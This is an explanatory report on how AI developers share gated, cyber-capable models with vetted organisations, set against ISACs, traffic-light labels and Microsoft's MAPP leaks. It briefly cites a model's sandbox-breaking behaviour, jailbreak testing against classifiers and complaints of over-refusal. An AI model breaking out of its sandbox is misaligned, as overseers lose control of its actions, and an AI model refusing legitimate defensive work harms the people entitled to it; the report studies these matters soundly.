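# Shared Access to Dangerous AI Capabilities Among Vetted Organisations: Admission, Confidentiality and Exit

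## What is a shared access arrangement, and why do developers use one?

A shared access arrangement lets a limited group of outside organisations use an AI model that its developer will not offer to the public in the same form. These models can find and exploit flaws in software, and some can also help with hazardous biology. The developer checks each organisation before admitting it and sets terms for what it may do with the model, what it may tell outsiders, and what happens when access ends. A gated model is an AI model, or a less restricted version of one, that only approved organisations may use. An access programme is the set of rules and contracts under which a developer provides a gated model. A member is an organisation inside the programme, though developers variously call members partners, participants or customers.

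The idea underlying the programmes dates from at least 2022, when the researcher Toby Shevlane described structured access, in which a developer keeps control of its model and lets outsiders use it only indirectly, so that it can restrict dangerous uses without blocking safe ones. Ordinary chatbots already work roughly this way. The programmes of 2026 also distinguish between users, so one organisation can get an answer to a request that would be refused if it came from another.

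### Why refusing every risky request hinders defenders

Much of the routine work in software security is dual use (useful for both protection and harm). A penetration tester breaks into a client's systems, with permission, to learn how a criminal would do it. A security team that suspects a flaw may need to write a working exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) to tell whether the flaw is real and how urgently it needs repair. An attacker and a defender can therefore send an AI model the same request, word for word. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave this as a reason for caution when it launched two new models in June 2026. It said that queries that are beneficial when they come from a security professional or a biologist could be dangerous when they come from someone malicious.

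Safeguards block or reroute dangerous requests. Many are classifiers, separate AI systems that screen what goes into and comes out of the main model. Because the text of a request reveals little about the person who wrote it, strict settings block penetration testers along with criminals, and loosening them helps both groups. Vetting gives developers the missing information about the user. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, holds that risk depends on the user as well as the model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

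Refusals also hinder defenders more than attackers. A hospital's security team that follows the developer's rules goes without the answer, while an attacker can look elsewhere. Some security researchers have complained that the limits on the lower tier of OpenAI's programme put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) with the guardrails removed. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites TechCrunch for this complaint. The size of the disadvantage depends on how far the open models trail the gated ones, which changes from month to month.

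### One model in two versions

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, which differ in the safeguards that run around it. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor (distillation). When a classifier detects one of these, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Claude Mythos 5 has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. The company also planned a third version for biomedical researchers, with the biology safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards on.

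A week before Fable 5's release, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release, and that making them both strong and precise was a major challenge. By the time of the release, Anthropic judged the safeguards strong enough. An external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards across the board), although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. But Anthropic gave up precision for the time being. It tuned the classifiers to err on the side of blocking, accepted that they would catch some harmless requests, and put the share of affected sessions at under 5%. That average understates the effect on professional penetration testers, whose requests fall squarely in the blocked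 area.

The classifiers have since become more precise. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2, released in November, than with Fable 5.1. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the fall as about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. Fable still blocks penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research. So with better classifiers fewer people need membership, but those who do dual-use work for a living still need it.

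The two versions hardly differ outside the blocked areas. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, and attributes the gap to tasks in which the safeguards intervened. Both versions cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a short fragment of text), so members pay nothing extra per token for the wider permissions.

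GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to the highest tiers of its programme, is a version of GPT-5.4 with further training for defensive security work. It refuses less and can reverse-engineer compiled software without the source code. The Vanguard USA, citing the trade publication CyberScoop, reports that OpenAI claims the later GPT-6 Cyber outperforms its general model, GPT-6 Astra, on most cyber tasks, even where Astra does not refuse. An organisation outside OpenAI's programme therefore lacks some ability as well as some permissions, whereas one outside Anthropic's has the same model as the members, except that classifiers withhold some answers.

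### The original case for gating

Anthropic made the fullest public argument for a closed group on 7 April, when it announced an unreleased model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

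The argument is that other developers will soon have equally capable models, and some may release them without effective safeguards. In June Anthropic estimated that this would take 6 to 12 months. Anyone could then search the world's software for flaws to exploit. But those flaws already exist, and attackers can't use the ones that maintainers fix first. The developer should therefore withhold the model from the public and first give access to those who maintain the most widely used code. On this argument, restricting access gives members time, and its value depends on how they use that time.

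Repair is the weak point, and Anthropic itself wrote in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. If members find flaws faster than maintainers can fix them, the programme accumulates known, unpatched vulnerabilities that would be very valuable to a thief. The premise about capability is better supported, even though most of the evidence came from the company that sells the model, because maintainers have patched the named flaws and Anthropic has published technical details for some of them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, cites an Axios report that Anthropic had privately warned senior US officials that the model made large-scale attacks more likely that year.

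Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a way for the laboratories to earn money from their most capable cyber models while still controlling them. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the first members, after which it would charge them $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Charging for access gives a developer a business reason to enlarge the group, despite the security reason to keep it small. The developers also do not claim that vetting is completely reliable. *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for OpenAI's programme, says its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

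By August Anthropic had refined the argument, writing in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the danger is greatest when users can steer the model directly and much lower when they receive only a specific output, such as a patch. It therefore made Mythos 5 available through Claude Security, which scans a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. These customers benefit from the gated model without joining the programme, so the strictest vetting can focus on organisations that prompt the model themselves.

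### Contracts, clubs and clearinghouses

Organisations can share a dangerous capability, or its results, under several legal forms, which differ in who can enforce a promise against whom.

The simplest shared access arrangement is a set of separate contracts, in which each member makes promises only to the developer. The developer can enforce these unusually well because it runs the model, can monitor its use and can close an account without going to court. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for the company's current programme, describes one form of automatic enforcement. In the two higher tiers, if an organisation on Anthropic's developer console gives more people access than its tier allows, all its workspaces lose the gated access until the number comes down. Serving customers without approval is grounds for removal. However, such contracts create no duties between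 members. If a bank used the model to find a flaw in another member's product and then talked about it carelessly, the product's maker would ordinarily have no claim under the bank's contract with the developer, unless that contract expressly gave it one. The maker could complain to the developer and hope for action.

Members of a club accept common rules and owe duties to one another, typically to contribute information and to share what they receive only within agreed limits. The established examples are information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), membership bodies through which organisations in a sector such as banking exchange threat information. A club can enforce confidentiality and fair exchange mainly through the threat of expulsion, since an expelled member loses everything the others supply. It cannot easily police how members use a model unless it runs the model itself or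 the developer gives it usage records.

A clearinghouse pools findings (the suspected or confirmed flaws that members discover) and passes them to whoever must act on them, but provides no model. It can set an embargo, an agreed period of secrecy, and stop sending findings to a recipient that leaks. It cannot control how the finder used a model to get them. But it can reach organisations that no developer would admit. For example, a small water utility could receive a warning about its own equipment without ever using a model. The US government nearly adopted a similar arrangement in May. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* describes a planned executive order under which the government could have told critical institutions about flaws found by AI systems before those systems were publicly released. Objections from President Trump and the technology industry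 reportedly delayed the signing at the last minute.

On the public evidence, most AI access programmes so far are sets of separate contracts between the developer and each organisation. The announcement of Project Glasswing, the programme Anthropic built around Mythos Preview, lists eleven companies and foundations beside Anthropic and describes a common effort, but it commits partners to share information and best practices only "to the extent they're able". Anthropic reported in June that members were sharing, apparently voluntarily, though the private agreements may commit them to more. The announcement also suggested that an independent body might be the best home for the work in the medium term. The programme that absorbed Glasswing in October instead has each organisation apply to Anthropic and accept Anthropic's terms, and OpenAI also takes applications one organisation at a time.

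### The programmes of 2026

OpenAI started its programme first, in February, the same month it released the first model it classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. The programme was then called Trusted Access for Cyber. By August OpenAI was running vetted access under the name Daybreak, with a Blue tier for defenders and a Red tier for offensive testing. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, reported that the higher tier came with a more advanced model, and TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* covered GPT-5.6-Cyber, which arrived at the same time. Daybreak appears to continue the February programme, as the invitation to join in OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, leads to a form whose address still contains the words "trusted access for cyber". Anthropic's latest release is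 the pair of models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI introduces Trusted Access for Cyber, with identity checks for individuals and a limited partnership for organisations | Help Net Security |
| 7 April | Anthropic launches Project Glasswing with eleven partners and over 40 further organisations | Anthropic |
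| 2 June | Anthropic extends Glasswing to about 150 more organisations | Anthropic |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing members | Anthropic |
| 11 August | OpenAI divides Daybreak into Blue and Red tiers | TechRadar |
| 21 August | Anthropic makes Mythos 5 available through Claude Security | Anthropic |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens a three-tier Cyber Verification Program and begins moving Glasswing members into its top tier | Anthropic |
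| 5 November | OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber first to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers | The Vanguard USA |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.2 and invites applications from cybersecurity and biomedical organisations | Anthropic |
| 15 December | Date set for stricter login rules in the lowest tier of the Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic |

The October change merged two different programmes. Until then, the Cyber Verification Program had been a free scheme for professionals whose legitimate work was repeatedly blocked by safeguards, and Anthropic limited it to the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. Access to Mythos came through Glasswing. The new programme covers all three model families. Glasswing members did not have to reapply, and the October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lets them keep using their existing models under their existing terms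 while they move to the new tier for newer ones. A founding member may therefore hold two sets of terms with Anthropic at once.

### Admission, confidentiality and exit

A shared access arrangement, whatever its legal form, needs a way to decide which organisations to admit. The group must be large enough to protect important systems, but if it grows too large it will eventually include someone careless or hostile. Developers ask applicants to prove their identity, describe their work and attest to their security controls, but it is harder to judge how much damage an organisation could do, or allow, if that evidence turned out to be misleading.

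A shared access arrangement has to protect both what members reveal to the developer and what they discover. The developer wants to see what members are doing, and Anthropic by default keeps all Mythos traffic for 30 days for safety monitoring, so members expose their own code and weaknesses to the company. Members also find flaws that attackers could exploit if the details leaked before a repair. Anthropic had the same problem with its own discoveries in April, and for many unrepaired flaws it published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that lets it prove later what it knew without revealing the details now. Total secrecy would defeat the purpose, however, because Glasswing also promised to share its lessons with the rest of the industry.

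A developer's technical control helps least when a member leaves. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A government can also force it to do so, as the US government did with its order against Mythos 5 on 12 June, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations*. Closing the account stops new findings but does not retrieve the old ones, or the exploits and working methods that the former member's staff have already learned. To protect those, the developer must rely on survival clauses, which are contract terms that stay in force after the contract ends, and on having chosen the member well.

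## How do information-sharing bodies in critical infrastructure bind their members?

Banks, power companies and water utilities have shared sensitive security information for more than 25 years, mostly through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). ISAC contracts are an obvious model for access programmes, since an ISAC also has to admit organisations, keep secrets and deal with members that leave. Most of these contracts keep some duties in force after a member leaves, but give the ISAC few ways to enforce them.

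### Where ISACs came from and how they work

Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) date from *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (PDD-63), which President Clinton issued on 22 May 1998. Automation had linked power, finance, water and telecommunications systems that were once largely separate, which left them more exposed to attacks and accidents. Clinton preferred companies to join the protection effort voluntarily and reserved regulation for cases where the market had materially failed. He therefore told officials to encourage infrastructure owners to create their own centre. According to an abstract from the Office of Justice Programs, this centre would gather and analyse companies' information and pass the results to industry and to a warning centre run by the FBI.

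The directive mostly describes a single centre, but industries formed separate ones. The electricity sector's E-ISAC began in 1999 and belongs to NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which also writes and enforces the grid's reliability rules. Membership is free, and E-ISAC had about 1,800 members and partners by January 2024, according to NERC's *E-ISAC Celebrates 25 Years of Cyber and Physical Security Leadership and Collaboration*. FS-ISAC (finance) and IT-ISAC (information technology) have their own boards and charge annual fees. FS-ISAC's *Member Benefits* describes fee tiers based on a firm's industry and size, while IT-ISAC sells gold, silver and bronze memberships.

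FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, in effect since 2022, describe how members exchange information. A bank that notices a phishing campaign, for example, can submit what it knows. Software extracts the technical traces, such as the internet addresses the attackers used, and checks them against other sources. Analysts may add an assessment. FS-ISAC then sends an alert to the relevant groups of members without naming the bank. Contributions are voluntary, so a member can pay its fee and read what others share without submitting anything.

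FS-ISAC also invites members to submit flaws that are not yet public and methods of exploiting them. A bank that found a flaw with a gated model could therefore warn its peers through this existing channel, if its contract with the developer allowed it.

### Who may join, and who learns where a report came from

FS-ISAC vets applicants and limits full membership to regulated financial firms and trade associations. Vendors of security products sign a different agreement and cannot use the platform that holds the alerts. A US bank or credit union with assets under $1 billion can choose to receive only the most critical warnings. Regulators are excluded, except for specifically authorised staff who need the information for a purpose such as protecting their own systems.

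Other sectors have different admission rules. E-ISAC is open to investor-owned and publicly owned electricity utilities, according to the ISAO Standards Organization. WaterISAC's *Terms and Conditions* (2025) admit water utilities from the United States and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, along with their contractors and the government and police bodies that support them. IT-ISAC's *Membership Agreement* requires an applicant to supply documents such as its articles of incorporation and annual report, and gives IT-ISAC sole discretion over whether it qualifies. Such documents show that the applicant is a real company in the right industry but reveal little about how well it keeps secrets.

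All three of the larger industry bodies let members contribute anonymously. FS-ISAC names a source only if the source agrees, and it shares nothing from a member with government partners without that member's permission. At IT-ISAC, anonymity is the default, and both the member and the centre must make reasonable efforts to remove identifying details. E-ISAC members can post to its portal with or without their names (E-ISAC, *Information Sharing Guide*, 2026), and staff remove identifying details before sending a report more widely unless the member has explicitly approved including them.

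### Why E-ISAC keeps its parent's enforcement staff out

Anonymity among members would not be enough to get electric utilities to report attacks, because NERC can penalise utilities that break its reliability standards, some of which concern cybersecurity. Suppose an attacker enters a utility's network through a system that should have received a security update months earlier. Reporting the attack would warn others, but it would also supply evidence of the utility's own violation. If the report could lead to a fine, the utility's lawyers would have good reason to advise silence.

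NERC therefore separates E-ISAC from its compliance staff. In a statement to Utility Dive, it described a code of conduct that prohibits E-ISAC staff from sharing information about potential violations and bars compliance staff from seeking it. The two groups work separately, with a firewall between their networks. Utilities must still file every report that the reliability standards or other laws require, and E-ISAC warns members in its guide that a voluntary report does not replace a mandatory one.

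It is hard to tell how well this works. Utility Dive covered a commission's report which concluded that the structure of the sharing channels may be hindering some efforts to reduce risk, and called this "an obstacle without an obvious solution". If E-ISAC moved out of NERC, it would probably lose funding and relationships on which its services depend. NERC's reply describes the rules but offers no evidence that utilities trust them. The membership figure doesn't show how well the arrangement works either, since a utility can join and read the alerts without reporting its own embarrassing incidents.

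Utilities relied on legal protections in CISA 2015 when they shared information with the government. As Congress considered whether to renew the law, NERC's *Statement on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* said that E-ISAC's own exchange would continue as usual because E-ISAC is a private entity.

### What the traffic-light labels mean

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) sets how far a member may pass on the information in a report it receives. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, released version 2.0 of the standard in August 2022. The US agency CISA (2023) set 1 November 2022 as the date it would move to the new version, which renamed the WHITE label CLEAR and added AMBER+STRICT. The definitions below follow FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*.

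| Label | Who may have the information | When a source would choose it |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individual recipients, such as the people present at a meeting | Acting on it carries significant risk to the privacy, reputation or operations of those involved |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The source wants the limits of AMBER but does not want clients to receive it |
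| AMBER | People who need to know in the recipient's organisation and among its clients | Recipients need support to act on it, but wider sharing would carry risk |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, though never through public channels | It would help the community to be aware of it |
| CLEAR | Anyone, subject to copyright | It carries little or no foreseeable risk of misuse |

"Clients" here means those who receive cybersecurity services from the recipient. "Community" means the cybersecurity and defence community unless the source defines it otherwise. The source chooses the label and may add restrictions. A recipient that wants to share more widely must get the source's explicit permission.

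A Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label has no legal force of its own. FIRST describes TLP as "not a formal classification scheme" and did not design it to govern encryption or licensing. Someone who forwards an email labelled AMBER without having agreed to any terms breaks a professional custom, and colleagues may stop sharing information with them. The original sender would need a legal basis other than the label to bring a claim.

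ISACs make Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) labels contractually binding by writing them into their membership terms. FS-ISAC's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations* notes that the Operating Rules codify the system, so a member that leaks an AMBER alert breaks its contract as well as the custom. The contractual definitions can differ from FIRST's. FS-ISAC's 2022 rules still use WHITE, and they let a member share AMBER information with service providers that have a contractual duty of confidentiality, whereas FIRST's definition refers to clients. A company that belongs to several bodies may therefore have to handle the same label in slightly different ways.

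ISACs vary more in how they treat unlabelled information. FS-ISAC and WaterISAC treat it as AMBER. IT-ISAC, which uses its own confidentiality markings, treats an unmarked submission as non-confidential. Its agreement protects a secret shared in conversation only if the speaker states its category at the time and follows up with a marked document within ten business days. FS-ISAC's default is much safer for information about software flaws, because the information stays protected even if a hurried employee forgets to label it.

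TLP is also awkward for software flaws. If a finding is labelled AMBER, a recipient may tell its own clients but not the maintainer of the faulty software, who is the only one able to fix it. The finder would have to contact the maintainer separately or give recipients permission to do so. The labels also restrict only who may have the information, so a recipient could use the flaw to attack someone and still comply with RED. FS-ISAC's *End User License Agreement* partly addresses this by restricting members to internal operational uses. Groups set up specifically for unpublished flaws, such as Microsoft's programme for security vendors and the linux-distros mailing list, have their own rules.

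### Sanctions and exit

The usual sanction is exclusion. Under its licence agreement, FS-ISAC may end a member's access immediately for any violation and keep the fees. Because members compete with one another, the rules also forbid them to discuss prices or business plans through FS-ISAC, or to organise a boycott of a supplier. The board reviews any breach and can terminate the membership.

E-ISAC's guide contains no terms on sanctions, resignation, expulsion, return of material or duties that continue after a member leaves. It is an introduction to sharing, not a contract, so members may still be bound by such terms elsewhere. The other three bodies' documents are more specific.

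| | FS-ISAC | IT-ISAC | WaterISAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resignation | No procedure in the Operating Rules | At any time by written notice, without a refund | No procedure in the terms |
| Expulsion | Possible for any violation, with immediate loss of access | For material breach, or if the board finds that the member no longer qualifies or is no longer in good standing | Possible for any violation |
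| Return of material | Once no longer needed or on request, unless law, regulation or contract requires its retention | No clause | On request at any time, including all copies |
| Duties after exit | TLP limits and confidentiality continue, with no end date | Confidentiality continues, but only until two years after receipt | All terms continue |

FS-ISAC's contracts for related groups give some detail on resignation. The *Managed Security Services Provider Subscriber Agreement* renews each year and lets the subscriber leave without cause 30 days before renewal. The *CERES Forum Agreement*, which covers central banks and regulators, has the same exit term and also requires subscribers to report promptly if they stop being eligible.

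Duties that continue after a member leaves are common at other bodies too. At MS-ISAC, which serves US state and local governments, a member can resign at any time by written notice but must continue to protect the data it received. Health-ISAC members can also resign at any time, but they get no refund and cannot transfer their membership to another organisation. The ban on transfers matters when one company buys another, because the buyer may not have passed the admission checks.

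The two-year limit weakens IT-ISAC's survival clause because the period runs from the day a member receives the information, regardless of when the member leaves. A member that resigns 23 months after receiving an alert has to protect it for only one more month.

IT-ISAC's financial remedies are also weak. The agreement caps liability for a breach of confidentiality at twice the dues for the previous twelve months. A hypothetical member that paid $10,000 would owe at most $20,000, however much damage the leak did. The only parties to the agreement are IT-ISAC and the individual member, and it denies enforceable rights to anyone else. A company whose secret another member leaked would therefore seem to have no claim under the leaker's agreement. Access programmes based on separate contracts have the same gap, so joining a shared body does not guarantee that members have enforceable duties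 to each other.

FS-ISAC comes closer to imposing mutual duties on its members. A recipient must protect information for the benefit of whoever disclosed it, return it at that party's request, and tell FS-ISAC at once if it loses any. It is less clear whether one member could bring a case directly against another. Disputes go to private arbitration, and neither side may reveal a case's existence without the other's consent unless the law requires disclosure. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often FS-ISAC enforces its rules or whether members fear the consequences.

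WaterISAC's terms entitle it to seek an injunction (a court order to stop a disclosure), the strongest remedy in these documents, and state that money could not adequately compensate for a leak. An injunction could help if WaterISAC learned of a leak in advance. Public bodies may have to release documents under freedom of information laws, so the terms also bar members from keeping, recording or printing sensitive information that they cannot protect from public disclosure. A TLP label would not solve this problem, since FIRST does not intend its labels to affect such laws.

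### The versions for AI developers

AI developers have their own information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. The member firms signed it in March 2025. The Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes three categories of information: flaws in the models, such as jailbreaks or the poisoning of training data; threats, meaning attempts to break into models or manipulate them; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as offensive hacking.

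Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement between firms. It appears to be in use, since the Forum's *Progress Update* reports that firms have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this has helped them make their models safer. That is the Forum's assessment of its own work. The agreement does not appear to be public, so it is unclear what would happen to a firm that leaked a competitor's secret or left the Forum. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (2026) was still calling for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage responsible sharing, which suggests that firms continue to see some legal or commercial risk in it.

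The Forum does little to bind the organisations that use gated models. Only developers belong to it, and they mainly share information about flaws in AI models, whereas a bank or hospital with a gated model finds flaws in ordinary software. Some companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, belong to the Forum and also received access to Mythos Preview, so they may owe separate duties to the Forum's members and to Anthropic about the same model.

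The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a broader body, an AI-ISAC led by the Department of Homeland Security that would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure sectors. Under the 1998 model, by contrast, the government encouraged companies to run the centre themselves. A government-led centre would have easier access to official intelligence, but it would have to persuade companies that their reports would not reach regulators. The plan did not specify who could join or what would bind members, and the AI-ISAC's current status is uncertain.

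### Information cannot be recalled, but a service can be switched off

ISACs are only partly comparable to access programmes, because an ISAC mainly distributes information while a developer provides a service and can close a member's account. When an ISAC expels a member, the former member still has the alerts it downloaded, and its staff remember what they read. A clause on returning material may lead an honest organisation to delete its files, but the ISAC can't check that no copy remains.

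However, a gated model's outputs are as hard to recall as an ISAC's alerts. If a bank uses the model to write a working exploit for a flaw in its payment software and then leaves the programme, the developer has no more control over the exploit than FS-ISAC has over an old alert. The survival clauses for such outputs arguably need to be stricter than an ISAC's, because an exploit is more directly useful to an attacker than most of what ISACs circulate.

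Some ISAC services resemble access programmes more closely. In one E-ISAC programme, run with the US Department of Energy, devices on a utility's network collect data for analysts to study. In another, called VISOR, E-ISAC searches public sources for a member's systems that are visible from the internet, and analysts review the results before sending the member a report. The member gets a list of its own weaknesses but never operates the search tool. Anthropic made a similar choice when it offered Mythos 5 through Claude Security. In both cases, the organisation leaves with far less than if it had used the tool freely.

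Fixed confidentiality periods also suit ISAC alerts better than findings. An attacker's internet address loses most of its value once the attacker moves elsewhere, so two years may be long enough. A flaw in a water plant's control equipment could remain unrepaired for much longer, while a browser flaw might be fixed and public within weeks. It would make more sense for secrecy about a finding to end when the flaw is repaired, although the parties would then have to agree on how many users must have installed the fix before the details are safe to release.

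An expelled ISAC member loses warnings that stay valuable as long as other members keep contributing, whereas an expelled member of an access programme loses a model. Losing the model is a severe loss while no competitor offers anything similar but a much smaller one afterwards, so the threat of expulsion is likely to weaken as comparable models spread. In both cases, the threat does not deter a member that has already decided to leave.

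E-ISAC's experience points to a further problem for developers. A developer wants members to report their own mistakes, such as a stolen laptop that holds unpublished findings, but it also decides whether to suspend them. Members may hesitate to report for the same reason that utilities hesitate to tell NERC about an attack. Monitoring the model makes the developer less dependent on such reports, but it does not reveal what happens to the outputs afterwards. The developer could copy NERC and separate the staff who receive incident reports from those who punish violations. The separation would have to be slightly less strict, because a report might reveal that someone was still misusing the model, and the developer would then have to cut off access at once.

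## How have closed groups handled leaks of unpublished software flaws?

Two long-running groups give vetted organisations early notice of software flaws, so they resemble access programmes more closely than ISACs do. The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) tells security vendors about flaws in Microsoft's products shortly before Microsoft releases fixes. The linux-distros mailing list does much the same for teams that maintain versions of Linux and other open-source operating systems. MAPP binds its members by contract, while linux-distros relies mostly on professional trust. Details of embargoed flaws shared with each group have become public early, but the only culprit publicly named is a company that Microsoft expelled in 2012.

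### What Microsoft tells security vendors, and when

Every repair Microsoft releases reveals something about the flaw, because anyone can compare the old software with the new and work out what changed. Van Horenbeeck (2012), whose team ran Microsoft's MAPP programme, described a race between attackers and antivirus companies to study the repairs in this way. The antivirus companies used what they learned to write signatures (patterns by which their products recognise an attack). Microsoft launched MAPP in October 2008 to give the defenders a head start. The signatures protect customers who want to test a repair before installing it.

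Members received a technical explanation of each flaw, instructions for recognising a malicious file or network message, and a description of the traces an attack leaves. They also received proof-of-concept code, which triggers the flaw without doing damage, to test whether their products detected it. An attacker could use the same code to start building a real exploit. Members may not release their detection signatures before the fix comes out.

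Membership is free, but Microsoft's current published rules set fairly strict entry conditions. An applicant must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), sell products or services that actively protect Microsoft's customers, and show that it can keep the data safe. It must also disclose any obligation to report flaws to third parties. Companies that make attack tools, including penetration-testing tools, cannot join. OpenAI made the opposite choice when it created a Daybreak tier for offensive testing, though antivirus companies don't need to attack anything to use Microsoft's warnings.

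Members must also use the data they receive. They report to Microsoft 10 days after each monthly release on how useful the data was, and again after 30 days on which flaws they covered and what their products detected. A member that does too little faces suspension and possibly expulsion, so companies can't join just to read the data, as they can at FS-ISAC.

| MAPP tier | Notice before the monthly release | Who may have it |
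|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Members under a law or policy that makes them disclose flaws |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Members without such an obligation |
| ANS (Advance Notification Service) | 5 days | Experienced members that share threat data and have no such obligation |
| Validate | No published period | Invited members that test Microsoft's guidance and have no such obligation |

The notice periods have varied. In 2013 Microsoft lengthened the standard notice to three business days, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Extends MAPP To Incident Responders* (2013). Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys reports of flaws from researchers, said in SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak* that by 2025 the first notices were going out two weeks ahead. A longer notice helps vendors build better protection, but it also gives a leaker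 more time before a fix is available. The number of flaws a leak could expose is also growing. In *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026), Microsoft said it expected its monthly releases to keep getting larger as its own engineers and outside researchers increasingly use AI.

### The leak that Microsoft traced

In May 2011 the researcher Luigi Auriemma submitted a flaw in Windows' remote desktop feature to the Zero Day Initiative, along with a data packet built to trigger it. The Initiative used the packet in its own exploit, which it passed to Microsoft that August. Microsoft released a patch on 13 March 2012, and two days later it learned that someone had published code that could crash unpatched computers.

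Auriemma recognised his own packet in the code, which had appeared on a Chinese website. According to Computerwoche's *Microsoft blames security info-sharing program for attack code leak*, the file also contained the text "MSRC11678", a Microsoft case number. The number suggested that the copy had passed through Microsoft, and the Initiative denied being the source. But a case number identifies the flaw, not the recipient, so it could not by itself show which member had leaked the file. In *Proof-of-concept code available for MS12-020*, Wee (2012) acknowledged on Microsoft's behalf that the details appeared to match what MAPP members had received.

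On 3 May, seven weeks after the code appeared, Microsoft removed Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese network security company, from MAPP. Wee (2012), in *MAPP Update*, wrote that the company had breached its NDA and that Microsoft had strengthened its controls from the May release onwards. Microsoft did not explain how it had identified DPTech and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft partnership gives the boot to Chinese security firm*, declined to be more specific. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations* names DPTech as the source of the published code but gives no motive, and its reporters could not reach the company. The breach is well established on Microsoft's word, but outsiders still don't know whether DPTech leaked the code deliberately or carelessly.

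The leak did less damage than it could have because the code became public after the fix was released. Customers who updated quickly were safe, and Microsoft knew of no public code that let an attacker use the flaw to take over a computer.

### The leaks that Microsoft only suspected

In early 2021, hackers broke into Exchange email servers around the world. Microsoft blamed a Chinese espionage group it calls Hafnium. It had told the top tier of MAPP members about a critical flaw, and feared that members had then tipped off the hackers. In April, TechCentral reported that Microsoft was reconsidering how and when to share data with at least some of the programme's 81 members. Microsoft suspected at least two Chinese members, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025), but there was no public finding against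 them like the one against DPTech.

The same question arose in July 2025, over attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. The attackers breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains the US nuclear arsenal. Microsoft had notified MAPP members of the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Reuters' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*. Microsoft first saw attempts to exploit the flaws on 7 July, the day before it released fixes. Attackers got around the fixes almost immediately. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Says Chinese Hackers Exploiting SharePoint Flaws* (2025) reported that on 22 July Microsoft publicly blamed three groups based in China and said the state supported two of them. The Chinese government denied involvement.

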